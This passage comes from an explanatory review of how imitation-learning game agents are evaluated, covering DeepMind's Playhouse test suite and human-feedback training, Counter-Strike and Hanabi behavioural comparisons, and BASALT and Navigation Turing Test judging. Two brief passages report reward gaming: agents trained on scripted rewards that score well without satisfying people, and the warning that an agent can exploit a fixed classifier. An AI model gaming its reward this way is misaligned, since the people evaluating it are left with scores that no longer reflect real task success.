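Rare actions are hard to learn as well as to measure. In the Playroom, a setter typed about one message every 2,000 steps, and ordinary cloning produced very poor language no matter how long the team trained the network. So the team spread each message over several steps, one word at a time, and gave language 50 times the weight of movement in the training loss. The extra exercises also helped, because they gave the network something to learn about objects on every step.

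Reweighting can help with measurement in the same way, but someone has to decide which actions matter. Grasps are easy to pick out, but a turn at a junction looks the same in the data as a turn to see the furniture, and it's often only clear later which one mattered.

Idling is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team had already shortened every run of idle steps to two before training the Playroom agents, yet the GAIL agents still had worse loss and better human verdicts. Unless the validation recordings kept their idle steps, something else must have caused the mismatch. The obvious candidate is the GAIL agents' practice in situations that resulted from their own actions.

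### The Standardised Test Suite

Live sessions with people were the team's best measure, but they were slow. Each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or more than 180 hours of play. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced a cheaper method, the Standardised Test Suite, which works as follows:

1. The team picks scenarios from recordings of two people playing that no agent has trained on. The first suite had 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories such as lifting, arranging and counting, and included both easy and hard ones.
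2. The simulator replays the start of a recording. The agent receives everything the human solver saw, but its actions are forced to match the solver's.
3. At a set point, usually around when the setter gives the instruction, the agent takes control and acts by itself for a fixed time.
4. The agent plays each scenario ten times, which produces 1,600 continuations.
5. People watch the videos and mark the first moment at which the agent succeeds or fails.
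6. The agent's score is the percentage of continuations in which it succeeded.

If the instruction is to touch one of two candles with a pillow, every agent starts in the same room and position after that instruction. In a live session, one agent might get this task while another gets a much easier one. Ten attempts also show how consistent an agent is, which matters because the agents pick their actions partly at random.

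The raters' balanced accuracy was close to 90% on reference episodes with known answers. Evaluating an agent took less than a sixth of the human time of live sessions, mainly because a rater can skip through a video and doesn't have to think up instructions. With 25% fewer raters, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month. The team evaluated more than 500 agents in all and raised its best score by 24%.

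The suite can also test agents that are too slow to play live, including the team's best agent, a 165-million-parameter version of MIA. Unlike the original MIA, this agent received its previous action as an input, the same input that encouraged copying in Pixels2Play. It differed from the original in several other ways, so its score doesn't show whether this input helped, but the input evidently didn't ruin its play.

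### How well each measure matched live verdicts

The team ranked a set of agents by each measure and calculated the rank correlation with the agents' success in live sessions. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the measure picks the better of two agents, where guessing would give 50%, assuming that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live success | Chance of picking the better of two agents |
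|---|---|---|
| Log probability of human actions | 0.46 | 66% |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% |

Log probability is the negative of log loss, so a correlation of 0.46 means that agents with lower loss tended to do better. But choosing an agent by its test loss would have meant choosing the wrong one about a third of the time.

Log probability was probably less useful for the choices developers face than the full comparison suggests. The comparison included deliberately handicapped agents, such as one that couldn't see, and any sensible measure should rank those near the bottom. Many of the better agents had almost the same log probability, close to the best that any agent achieved. The team concluded that log probability is informative mainly about poor agents.

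The correlations are imprecise because the comparison had only about 19 agents, a number implied by the published p-values. A measured correlation of 0.46 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.75, and 0.81 with one from about 0.55 to 0.9. The order of the three measures is plausible, but the differences between their correlations could be quite different in another set of agents.

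Live success is also an imperfect standard. People gave weaker agents somewhat easier instructions, which made those agents look better than they were. Scores also varied between people and between sessions. The suite's scores agreed more closely with log probability and with scripted tasks than live success did, as one would expect if live success were the noisier measure. Some of the disagreement between test loss and live verdicts may therefore come from errors in the verdicts.

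Scripted tasks have a different weakness, which is that a programmer has to define success in advance. In the Playroom, "near" meant within one metre, and people scored only 0.65 when asked to place one object near another. In the Playhouse, changing the rule for scoring counting tasks could move an agent's score by up to 30%. An agent might also identify a blue object correctly and fail because it typed "sky blue".

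### Limits of the suite

The simulator has to restore the exact state of the world at the moment the agent takes over. The Playhouse team controlled its own simulator and still found this hard to build and maintain. Restoring the exact state would probably be impossible with a physical robot.

From that moment, the setter, the agent's human partner in the recording, also stands still, because the setter's later recorded actions would make no sense in response to what the agent does. This rules out tasks such as handing over an object or holding a conversation. The team suggested testing one reply at a time from a recorded conversation, but acknowledged that this would be a poor substitute for a real exchange.

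Starting from a human recording also spares the agent the effects of some of its own mistakes. In a five-minute live session, an agent that knocks over a table during the first task has to do the next one in a messier room. Distribution shift can still build up in the suite after the agent takes over, but it has less time to do so.

Raters also make mistakes. People playing the scenarios scored only about 73% on average, although experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, most often for not trying to do the task. The other 41 were due to the rating: 11 were plain errors, 15 were ambiguous and in 15 the rater had been very strict. Some raters failed a player for typing something unnecessary in the chat, so judgments of style can affect what is meant to be a measure of success.

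In the later paper *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), DeepMind's SIMA team trained agents to follow instructions in the Playhouse and in commercial games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. Restoring states in the commercial games was a problem. The team found "at most a weak correlation" between log probability and performance on anything beyond basic skills.

These games don't let researchers restore an exact state easily, so the team started each test from a saved game. Where a game displays text when the player completes a task, software read the text. Otherwise, judges rated a video, usually five of them, each with at least 16 hours' experience of the game. They had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task, so their verdicts are stricter than a check of the outcome alone. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the team's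 newer agent, which is built on Google's Gemini model. It still trains partly in the Playhouse, and its evaluations start from saved states that are not in its training data.

### Training on human verdicts

A developer who cares most about people's verdicts can train on them directly, as the team did in its fourth paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). People first played with an agent trained by cloning. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck would earn a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. The team collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes. The episodes included some where people played with each other and some where a person took over from a failing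 agent.

A second network, the reward model, learned to give each moment t of an episode a utility U(t), meaning how well things are going so far. It treats a positive mark between two moments as a sign that the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark as a sign that the rater prefers the earlier one. The probability that the later moment t′ is better is

P(t′ better than t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(t′) − U(t)))

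For example, if utility rises by 2 between the two moments, this probability is 88%. Comparing moments within one episode avoids judging whether a good answer about a colour is better than a good attempt at building a tower.

The agent then continued training by reinforcement learning while still imitating people. Its reward at each step was the rise in utility since the step before. The simulator replayed recordings of setters so that the agent had something to respond to.

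In live sessions, the resulting agent succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human rate and significantly more often than the agent trained only by cloning. It also finished tasks faster. On the scripted task of placing one object next to another, more cloning had stopped helping, but training on feedback roughly doubled the success rate. A feedback-trained agent with 71 million parameters outperformed a cloned agent with 165 million.

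The team also trained agents using their scores on the scripted tasks as the reward. These agents did well on those tasks, but human raters gave them low ratings.

| Training | Scripted tasks | Human ratings on the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | lowest of the three | below the feedback-trained agent |
| Cloning and human feedback | better than cloning on all six | highest |
| Scripted rewards | good | poor |

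The ratings in this comparison come from a new test suite of 162 scenarios, not from live sessions. The scenarios were taken from episodes in which people had been asked to challenge the agent, so they were harder and more varied than the scripted tasks. An agent that has practised six kinds of request may fail when someone asks for a tower of tissue rolls. Scores on the scripted tasks had shown fairly well which cloned agents were better, but they became a poor guide once an agent trained on those tasks. Human feedback improved both the scripted-task scores and the ratings.

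The choice of human-rated scenarios also affected which agents looked best, much as the choice of test recordings did for the *Minecraft* models. The team trained another agent with feedback rewards, but had it practise with an artificial setter instead of recorded ones. It matched the standard feedback-trained agent in live sessions and on an older, easier suite, but did significantly worse on the harder suite.

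The fourth paper doesn't compare test losses, so it can't show whether feedback made the agent better or worse at predicting people. But it does suggest a remedy for the weighting problem. Raters marked the moments they thought mattered, about 14 in a five-minute episode, or one every 320 steps. In effect, they picked out the decisive grasps and turns that barely affect an average over all steps.

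The raters' marks also have a weakness, because progress is easiest to see over a few seconds. If an agent must move a chair to reach a distant shelf, a rater may mark that move as a mistake. The team warned that an agent trained on such marks could become short-sighted and avoid necessary steps that look bad at the time.

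## Comparing agents' habits with people's in Counter-Strike and Hanabi

The Playhouse raters judged whether an agent had followed an instruction, not whether it had behaved like a person. Researchers can measure human-likeness without raters by recording games played by agents and by people, then comparing habits such as where players go, how long they survive and which risks they take. In these comparisons the agents play live, so the results include the effects of their own mistakes.

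### A Counter-Strike agent

In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent to play the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* from a small image of the screen. A script joined public games as a spectator, followed the best player and recorded 95 hours of play. Spectators can't see anyone's key presses, so the researchers wrote rules to infer them from the game's data. For example, a drop in a player's ammunition meant the player had fired. They then fine-tuned the agent on 3.3 hours of play by a strong player, whose controls they recorded directly.

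They tested it in deathmatch, a mode in which players score by killing opponents and rejoin the game after dying.

| Player | Kills per minute, against medium bots | Kills per death, against medium bots | Kills per minute, against people | Kills per death, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before fine-tuning | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Agent after fine-tuning | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
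| Built-in medium bot | 2.41 | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Casual gamer | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The fine-tuned agent clearly beat the built-in bots and did about as well as the casual gamer. The comparison with the gamer is rough because it relies on one person who played for ten minutes in each setting.

Pearce and Zhu also describe habits that a score wouldn't show. The agent paused in the middle of a turn, as if its mouse had reached the edge of the pad. It ran along ledges, jumped to see over obstacles and sometimes shot at the chickens that wander around the map. After fine-tuning, it occasionally moved behind cover to reload. Predicting the mid-turn pause lowers the test loss because people pause there, but pausing only makes an agent without a mouse pad look more human and doesn't help it play better.

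Other behaviour was less human. The agent soon forgot an enemy who had gone behind cover, and it ignored clues such as teammates firing in a particular direction. Its vertical aim was poor. About once every ten minutes it got into a position it could not recover from, and it moved badly in one corner of the map that people rarely visit.

How human the agent looked also depended on how it chose actions. Choosing movements at random made it jerky, so Pearce and Zhu had it always take the most likely movement. They had it choose at random whether to jump, fire or reload, because these actions seldom reach a probability of 50% and it would otherwise hardly ever do them.

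### Map coverage

Pearce and Zhu measured human-likeness by dividing the map into a 60 by 60 grid and recording how much time each player spent in each square. They compared the resulting distributions by earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of time moved multiplied by the distance it moves. If an agent spends 10% of its time five squares away from where people would spend it, and otherwise matches them, the earth mover's distance is 0.5.

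| Whose positions | Distance from public-server players | Distance from the strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Agent before fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.533 |
| Agent after fine-tuning | 0.941 | 0.349 |
| Built-in bot | 0.624 | 0.643 |
| The other human group | 0.977 | 0.970 |

Each agent moved most like the people whose play it had last trained on, and was closer to them than the built-in bot was. But the two human groups differed more from each other than the bot differed from either. A researcher who judged how human a player was by distance from the public-server players would have rated the bot as more human than the strong human player.

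Where people go in a shooter depends on their weapons, opponents and skill, all of which differed between the two human groups. Map coverage can therefore show which people an agent resembles, but a large distance from human coverage doesn't show that the agent moves like a machine.

Coverage is also an average over time, so it can hide rare failures, just as test loss can. If an agent spends 1% of its time stuck in a corner, ten squares from where people would be, that adds only 0.1 to its distance from human coverage. Because the grid ignores the order in which players visit squares, an agent could also walk every route in the wrong direction and still match human coverage perfectly.

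### Where the agent gets stuck

The agent's trouble in a rarely visited corner suggests that it fails where training data are sparse. Liu, Zheng and Lin, in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, later plotted where it got stuck during ten minutes of play on a map of the fine-tuned agent's coverage. They counted it as stuck if it could not move for more than five seconds. Most failures were in sparsely visited areas right next to popular ones, and the agent was typically facing a wall, a corner or the sky.

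Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but the plot is weak evidence for it. The plot shows where the agent went, not where people went, although the agent's coverage was fairly close to the strong player's. The areas it seldom visited also tend to lie along the edges of the map, where there are more walls to get stuck on. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing how often the agent gets stuck at walls that people often pass and at walls that they seldom pass.

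The agent also played far worse than in the original study. On medium difficulty, Liu and colleagues measured 0.03 kills a minute for the model without their changes, less than a hundredth of the 3.72 that Pearce and Zhu reported for their fine-tuned agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that different hardware may have contributed. An agent playing this badly may get stuck for reasons that have little to do with its training data.

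Their failure counts are also hard to interpret. They report 30 to 42 wall failures a minute for different versions of the agent, but at most 12 five-second failures fit in a minute. The figures probably count each corrective turn made by a routine they wrote to free the agent.

Position may not be the best measure of where the data is thin. Liu and colleagues point out that players almost never stand close to a wall and face it, so the recordings can lack useful examples even in a busy corridor. A better map would divide the recordings by viewing direction and distance from the nearest wall as well as by position.

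### Moving like professionals

In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several of the movement habits of bots with those of people and asked human raters about the same bots. Their bot, MLMove, uses a small neural network for movement and hand-written rules for aiming and firing. It plays Retakes, a practice mode in which up to four attackers have 40 seconds to defuse a bomb guarded by up to three defenders.

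The network was trained on 98 hours of professional play on one map, with another 25 hours kept for testing. Eight times a second, it receives every player's position and team and the state of the bomb, and predicts how each player will move. It chooses among 97 options: 16 directions at three speeds, each with or without a jump, plus standing still. Training minimises the usual log loss.

The researchers then had MLMove play against itself from the starting positions of 1,430 human test rounds, and repeated this five times. They did the same with the game's built-in bot and with RuleMove, a bot whose movement rules a skilled player had developed over several months. RuleMove aims and fires by the same rules as MLMove. The table shows how far each bot's habits were from the professionals', so lower numbers are more human-like. The first four rows are earth mover's distances, and the next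 two are errors in how often the bots used particular team formations.

| Habit | MLMove | RuleMove | Built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Positions from which players killed someone | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Attackers approaching from several sides | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| Defenders spreading out | 13% | 42% | 87% |
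| Raters' order among the bots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

MLMove also left high ground and abandoned good defensive positions about as rarely as professionals did. The other bots made these two common mistakes much more often.

Fifteen people watched four unlabelled overhead videos of each of eight rounds, one showing the real professionals and one showing each bot. They ranked the four by how well the movement matched what they expected of people. The professionals came first, followed by MLMove, RuleMove and the built-in bot. Durst and colleagues report tiny p-values for every difference, but their test treats the ranks as independent even though they came from only 15 people and eight rounds. The gaps were large enough that the order is probably right for these rounds.

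The statistics mostly matched the raters' rankings. MLMove ranked first on five of the six habits in the table, and on four of the six the whole order was the same as the raters'. But with only three bots, a habit can easily match the raters' order by luck, and those four habits are closely related, so their matches are not independent evidence.

Survival time was the exception, because the built-in bot matched the professionals almost perfectly on it, yet raters found its movement the least human. An outcome like survival can match by accident when two errors cancel out. For example, a bot that exposes itself too often could live as long as a person if its opponents shoot badly.

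Too many of MLMove's players stayed alive for the full 40 seconds, which Durst and colleagues attribute to a cautious style of play found in the training data but not in the Retakes test rounds. The training data came from full competitive matches, so the model seems to have carried over habits from another mode of the same game. This looks like a milder version of the imported habits suspected in the pretrained Pixels2Play model.

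Durst and colleagues gave the network only the current situation, so that it couldn't simply repeat what players had just been doing. When they tested adding earlier positions, three of the four distances got worse, and only the one for shots per kill improved. The distance for map positions rose from 8.2 to 11.8, and the one for survival time rose from 4.9 to 7.7.

However, expert raters complained that MLMove jittered back and forth and rechecked areas it had already cleared. Pixels2Play had a similar problem when it wasn't given its past actions. Jitter barely changes map coverage, since the player stays in roughly the same place. The raters never saw the version of MLMove with a history, and they might have preferred it despite its worse distances.

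### Different statistics, different winners

When a study compares several models on many habits, the choice of habits can decide which model looks most human. In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) trained six networks to imitate 48.6 hours of play by 28 people in a shooter modelled on *VALORANT*. The networks, labelled A to F in order of size, had between 0.6 million and 36 million parameters. Each network then played against itself for hours, and the researchers compared seven of its habits with people's, separately for attack and defence.

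Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here P is the distribution of a habit among people (for example, the share of rounds with ten shots, eleven shots and so on), Q is the same distribution for the bot, and M is the average of P and Q. The result is 0 if the bot's distribution matches people's exactly. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite even when P and Q don't overlap.

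Every network except the smallest came first, or tied for first, on at least one habit. Justesen and colleagues picked D, with 15 million parameters, because it led most often. But D was among the worst at matching people's movement speed. Its divergence from people's speed in attack was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for B, which is a sixth of its size. B's positions on the map, measured by earth mover's distance, were the most human of the six in attack and the least human in defence.

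Counting wins gives every habit the same weight, including overlapping ones such as shots, kills and shots per kill. A player might notice that a bot always runs too fast long before noticing that it fires slightly too few shots. Justesen and colleagues then tested D, but not the other five networks, with human judges, so their study can't show whether people would also have chosen D.

### Conventions in Hanabi

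The card game Hanabi allows a much more precise test of rare habits, because a computer can calculate exactly how risky each play should be. Players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and the game ends when three lives are lost.

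Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so experienced players agree on extra meanings for them. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, but by convention it can mean "play this card now". In a more elaborate convention called the finesse, a hint about one card means that the partner should play a different card, which no one has given a hint about.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure such habits by the convention gap:

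gap = average probability of failure, taking hints literally − actual failure rate

In one collection of human games, people played an untouched card immediately after a colour hint about another card 193 times. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did, a gap of 63.9 percentage points. A gap this large on untouched cards is hard to explain without a shared convention, and the players came from an online community that teaches one, the finesse. A positive gap alone doesn't prove that players share a convention, since a partner who tends to give hints about playable cards would also produce a positive gap.

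### What the clones kept and lost

Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to test whether behavioural cloning preserves people's conventions. They trained one clone on 1,700 human games and, as a control, another on the same amount of play by an artificial agent called level 5. Both clones had the same network, settings and number of training steps. Level 5 came from a series of agents in which the first reads hints literally and each later one is trained to interpret the play of the one before. Before training the clones, the researchers registered their predictions, including that the clone trained on human games would keep the common colour-hint convention and lose the rarer human ones.

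When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. The table shows convention gaps in percentage points.

| Card played | People | Human clone | Level-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
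| A card other than the one a colour hint has just touched | 61.3 | −5.7 | 13.7 |
| A card other than the one a rank hint has just touched | 41.1 | −8.1 | 10.3 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 | 23.5 |
| Older card, never hinted | 43.2 | −17.6 | 18.3 |

The human clone kept the common colour-hint convention in full, but its advantage disappeared in the four rarer situations. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes play such cards, but apparently not in which situations they do so.

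Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to how rarely these situations occur. Plays right after a colour hint about the card made up 31.5% of plays in the human games, while each of the four rarer situations made up about 1%. At roughly 24 plays a game, the clone would have seen only about 450 plays of a newest, untouched card. The control supports the general point that cloning works with enough data. Across situations, the correlation between its convention gaps and level 5's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 training games to 0.97 with 20,000.

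A mismatched partner could also explain the human clone's losses. A finesse works only if the player giving the hint intends one, and the level-5 agent almost never does. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would sometimes have responded to one its partner had not intended, and failed. The control can't rule this out, because it learned from the same agent it was playing with.

An offline test would be cleaner here. The 158 human games kept out of training should contain about 40 plays that followed a colour hint about another card. If the clone gave the human's play a high probability in those situations, it had learned the convention and only lacked a partner who shared it. This test would use ordinary test loss, calculated for one rare situation at a time instead of averaged over all situations.

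The result also applies only to plain cloning on a small dataset. Some researchers already test cooperative agents with clones in place of human partners. In one such benchmark, the clones learned from 147,621 games and then received further training. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those clones, which may well have kept more of the rare conventions.

### How much a habit matters

A habit can differ greatly between two players without having much effect on the result. Fukushima and Puphal showed this by blocking some of the level-5 agent's conventions. The most important convention by their measure made up 12.6% of the agent's plays, with a gap of 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points a game, from an average of about 24, while blocking equally many plays at random lowered it by 0.27. The agent often made the same play a turn or two later. Blocking eight conventions together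 lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the drops from blocking each one separately, because the agent had fewer ways to work around the blocks.

Using more conventions didn't mean scoring higher either. People had a larger overall gap than the level-5 agent (26.2 points versus 21.7), but they averaged 18.5 points a game while the agent averaged 24.2.

None of these comparisons shows whose play people prefer. Durst and colleagues asked raters which movement looked human, but a bot can look human and still be a poor teammate. They also had experts play with and against their bots, which is closer to what a game developer would want to know. That test was inconclusive because the experts named the built-in bot as the least human but said they were too absorbed in the game to judge how the other players moved. Someone who is busy playing may not notice differences that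 are clear in an overhead video or in statistics from 1,430 rounds.

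## People as judges in BASALT and the Navigation Turing Test

A simple way to compare two agents is to show people a video of each and ask which plays better. The organisers of the MineRL BASALT contests did this in 2021 and 2022, using *Minecraft* tasks that no program could score. In the Navigation Turing Test, researchers also showed people pairs of videos, but asked which one showed a human player. Judges in both cases compared two videos at a time, whereas the Pixels2Play evaluators counted faults and the Playhouse raters marked single attempts as successes or failures.

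### Minecraft tasks without a score

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. Entrants built agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning farm animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the village's style. A program could check whether water is flowing, but not whether the picture is scenic. Entrants could use any method, and the organisers gave them recordings of people doing the tasks and a baseline agent trained by behavioural cloning.

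To compare two agents, the organisers ran both in the same *Minecraft* world and showed the videos to a paid judge, who said which agent had done the task better or called it a draw. They needed thousands of these comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking.

The 2022 contest used the same tasks, but entrants could start from OpenAI's VPT models. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that the judges were now workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had to pass a *Minecraft* quiz and justify every choice in writing. The organisers threw out 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 workers.

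### From votes to a ranking

Both contests used TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced in 2006. It describes each agent's skill by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty about that skill. An agent's performance in any one match is its skill plus random noise of size β, and the better performance wins. Leaving draws aside, each result changes the means as follows:

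winner's μ rises by (σ_w² / c) · v(t)

loser's μ falls by (σ_l² / c) · v(t)

where c = √(2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²) and t = (μ_w − μ_l) / c, with w for the winner and l for the loser. The factor v(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area to the left of t. It is small when the favourite wins and large after an upset. Each result also reduces both agents' σ, so later results move their ratings less.

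Suppose three new agents, A, B and C, each start with a mean of 25 and a σ of 8.3, and β is 4.2, all usual defaults. One judge prefers A to B, and another then prefers C to A.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| After A beats B | 29.2 ± 7.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| After C beats A | 25.0 ± 6.3 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 30.7 ± 6.9 |

A loses 4.2 points in the second match because C was expected to lose. If A had won, it would have gained only 2.5. No judge has compared B with C, but the ratings imply that C would beat B about 80% of the time, so the organisers didn't need many votes on every possible pair. In 2022 they also used the ratings to choose which videos to show next, picking the pairs that would reduce the uncertainty most.

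The ratings are meaningful only within one group of agents. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent's score in one year's contest can't be compared with another agent's score in the next year's.

### How the clones, the winners and people ranked

To combine the four tasks, the organisers took each agent's rating on a task, subtracted the average rating for that task, and divided by the standard deviation across agents, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. They then averaged each agent's four results.

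In 2021, the cloning baseline scored −0.21 and ranked below seven of the ten teams. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, well ahead of the fourth, which scored 0.05. Shah and colleagues thought that a second round of judging might well put those three in a different order. The winner, KAIROS, came first because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

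The judges could hardly distinguish the agents by how well they built houses. The agents' ratings on that task were all within 0.30 points of one another, while the typical uncertainty in a single agent's rating was about 0.7 points.

The organisers added two expert human players and an agent that acted at random to the 2022 comparison. The table shows selected scores.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
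|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

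Eight of the eleven listed teams beat the baseline, a VPT model fine-tuned by cloning. None came close to the human experts.

Neither contest's paper reports an entrant comparing training or test loss with the human ranking. For the top two entries of 2022, the comparison would have made little sense. GoUp combined a fine-tuned VPT model with image detectors and hand-written scripts, and a script for building a wall doesn't assign probabilities to a player's next action. UniTeam searched the human recordings for the moment most similar to the current one and copied the player's actions until the two situations became too different. Human judges can compare such agents with a neural network that predicts actions, even though log loss can't be used to do so.

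Voggite, the third-place entry, would have made a better test. It improved on the cloning baseline by giving rare actions, such as pouring out the water bucket, more weight in training and adding rules for what to do after them. The extra weight makes a network predict rare actions more often than people take them, which normally raises the ordinary test loss. Voggite may therefore have had a higher loss than the baseline even though judges rated it better, but the contest paper gives no losses.

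In 2021, the team NotYourRL found a gap between an offline score and play, although the score wasn't a loss on human actions. The team trained a reward model to predict which of two clips was better. The model was right more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training an agent on its rewards brought no visible improvement. The team had no time to collect human votes, so it labelled the clips by rule: human play beat agent play, agent play beat random play, and later clips beat earlier ones. A model can learn from these labels to tell a person from a struggling agent without learning what a good waterfall looks like. The team instead submitted an agent trained by imitation, which came third.

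### Agreement between BASALT judges

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides the 2022 votes, the videos and 361 hours of human demonstrations. Judges answered several questions about each pair, including which player was better overall and which seemed more human-like. The 3,049 comparisons contain 27,905 answers about 17 players: 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two experts.

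The BEDD paper doesn't report how often two judges agreed about the same pair of videos, and the released votes may include too few repeat judgments of the same pair to measure this. If each player had one video in each of ten worlds per task, there were 5,440 possible pairs, more than the number of votes.

The share of draws gives some idea of how hard the choices were. In 2022, judges called a draw in 28% of cave comparisons, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses. The figure in 2021 was 80%, but the organisers acknowledge that the drop could be due to their switch from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk.

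The extra questions reveal weaknesses that one overall vote would hide. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts did, but judges thought it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. The random agent should do well on the question of which player harmed the village least, because it gets so little done.

The judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per usable comparison. That is affordable for an annual contest but too expensive for checking every saved model during training.

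### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tried to automate judgments of human-likeness. Their agents learned through reinforcement learning, not imitation, to run to one of 16 places on the map of a commercial 3D game. A "symbolic" agent received only numbers such as its position and the direction of the goal, while a "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image.

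Sixty people each watched ten pairs of videos and said which video in each pair was more likely to show a human. Six of the pairs showed a human and an agent, which was the hybrid agent for half of the people and the symbolic agent for the rest. The other four pairs showed the two agents.

Judges picked out the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one, which suggests that the symbolic agent was slightly more human-like. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they chose the hybrid as more human-like, by 78% to 22% in one group and 62% to 38% in the other. TrueSkill can't represent such a result, because it ranks all agents on a single scale. The inconsistency may just come from the small number of videos in each comparison, since a later replication found the same median accuracy, 83%, against both agents. Devlin and colleagues suggest that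 the two groups may have differed because of the other videos they had seen.

The researchers then trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish human from agent recordings and compared their choices with the judges' majority vote.

| Input to the classifier | Agreement on person against agent | Agreement on agent against agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position coordinates (two classifiers) | 85% | 40% to 48% |
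| Video (three classifiers) | 63% to 77% | 23% to 48% |
| Map of the route (one classifier) | 58% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%. The best classifiers were fairly good at recognising people, although the judges' majority vote was right on all 12 pairs of a person and an agent. None of the classifiers was useful for judging which of two agents looked more human, which is what a developer usually needs to know. The test had only eight such pairs, but there is good reason to expect failure, because the training labels only marked each recording as human or agent. The classifiers therefore had no examples of one agent being more human-like than another.

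Devlin and colleagues also advise against using these classifiers as a training reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. In the Playroom, by contrast, the discriminator kept learning along with the agent.

### What the judges noticed

*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) studied hundreds of people's assessments of an agent that judges couldn't reliably tell from a person. A larger study, *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), tested the two original agents and a new one.

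The researchers had noticed that the original agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They trained the new agent with a penalty for each of these habits and let it turn by smaller angles. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so they were about equally good at the task. But the median judge identified the person in 83% of pairs with either original agent and in only 50% of pairs with the new one.

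By the researchers' definition, the new agent passed the test because the confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%. This standard is rather forgiving because each judge saw only six pairs. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the median judge would still get three out of six. The judges may therefore have been slightly better than chance at recognising the agent, even though the median doesn't reflect it.

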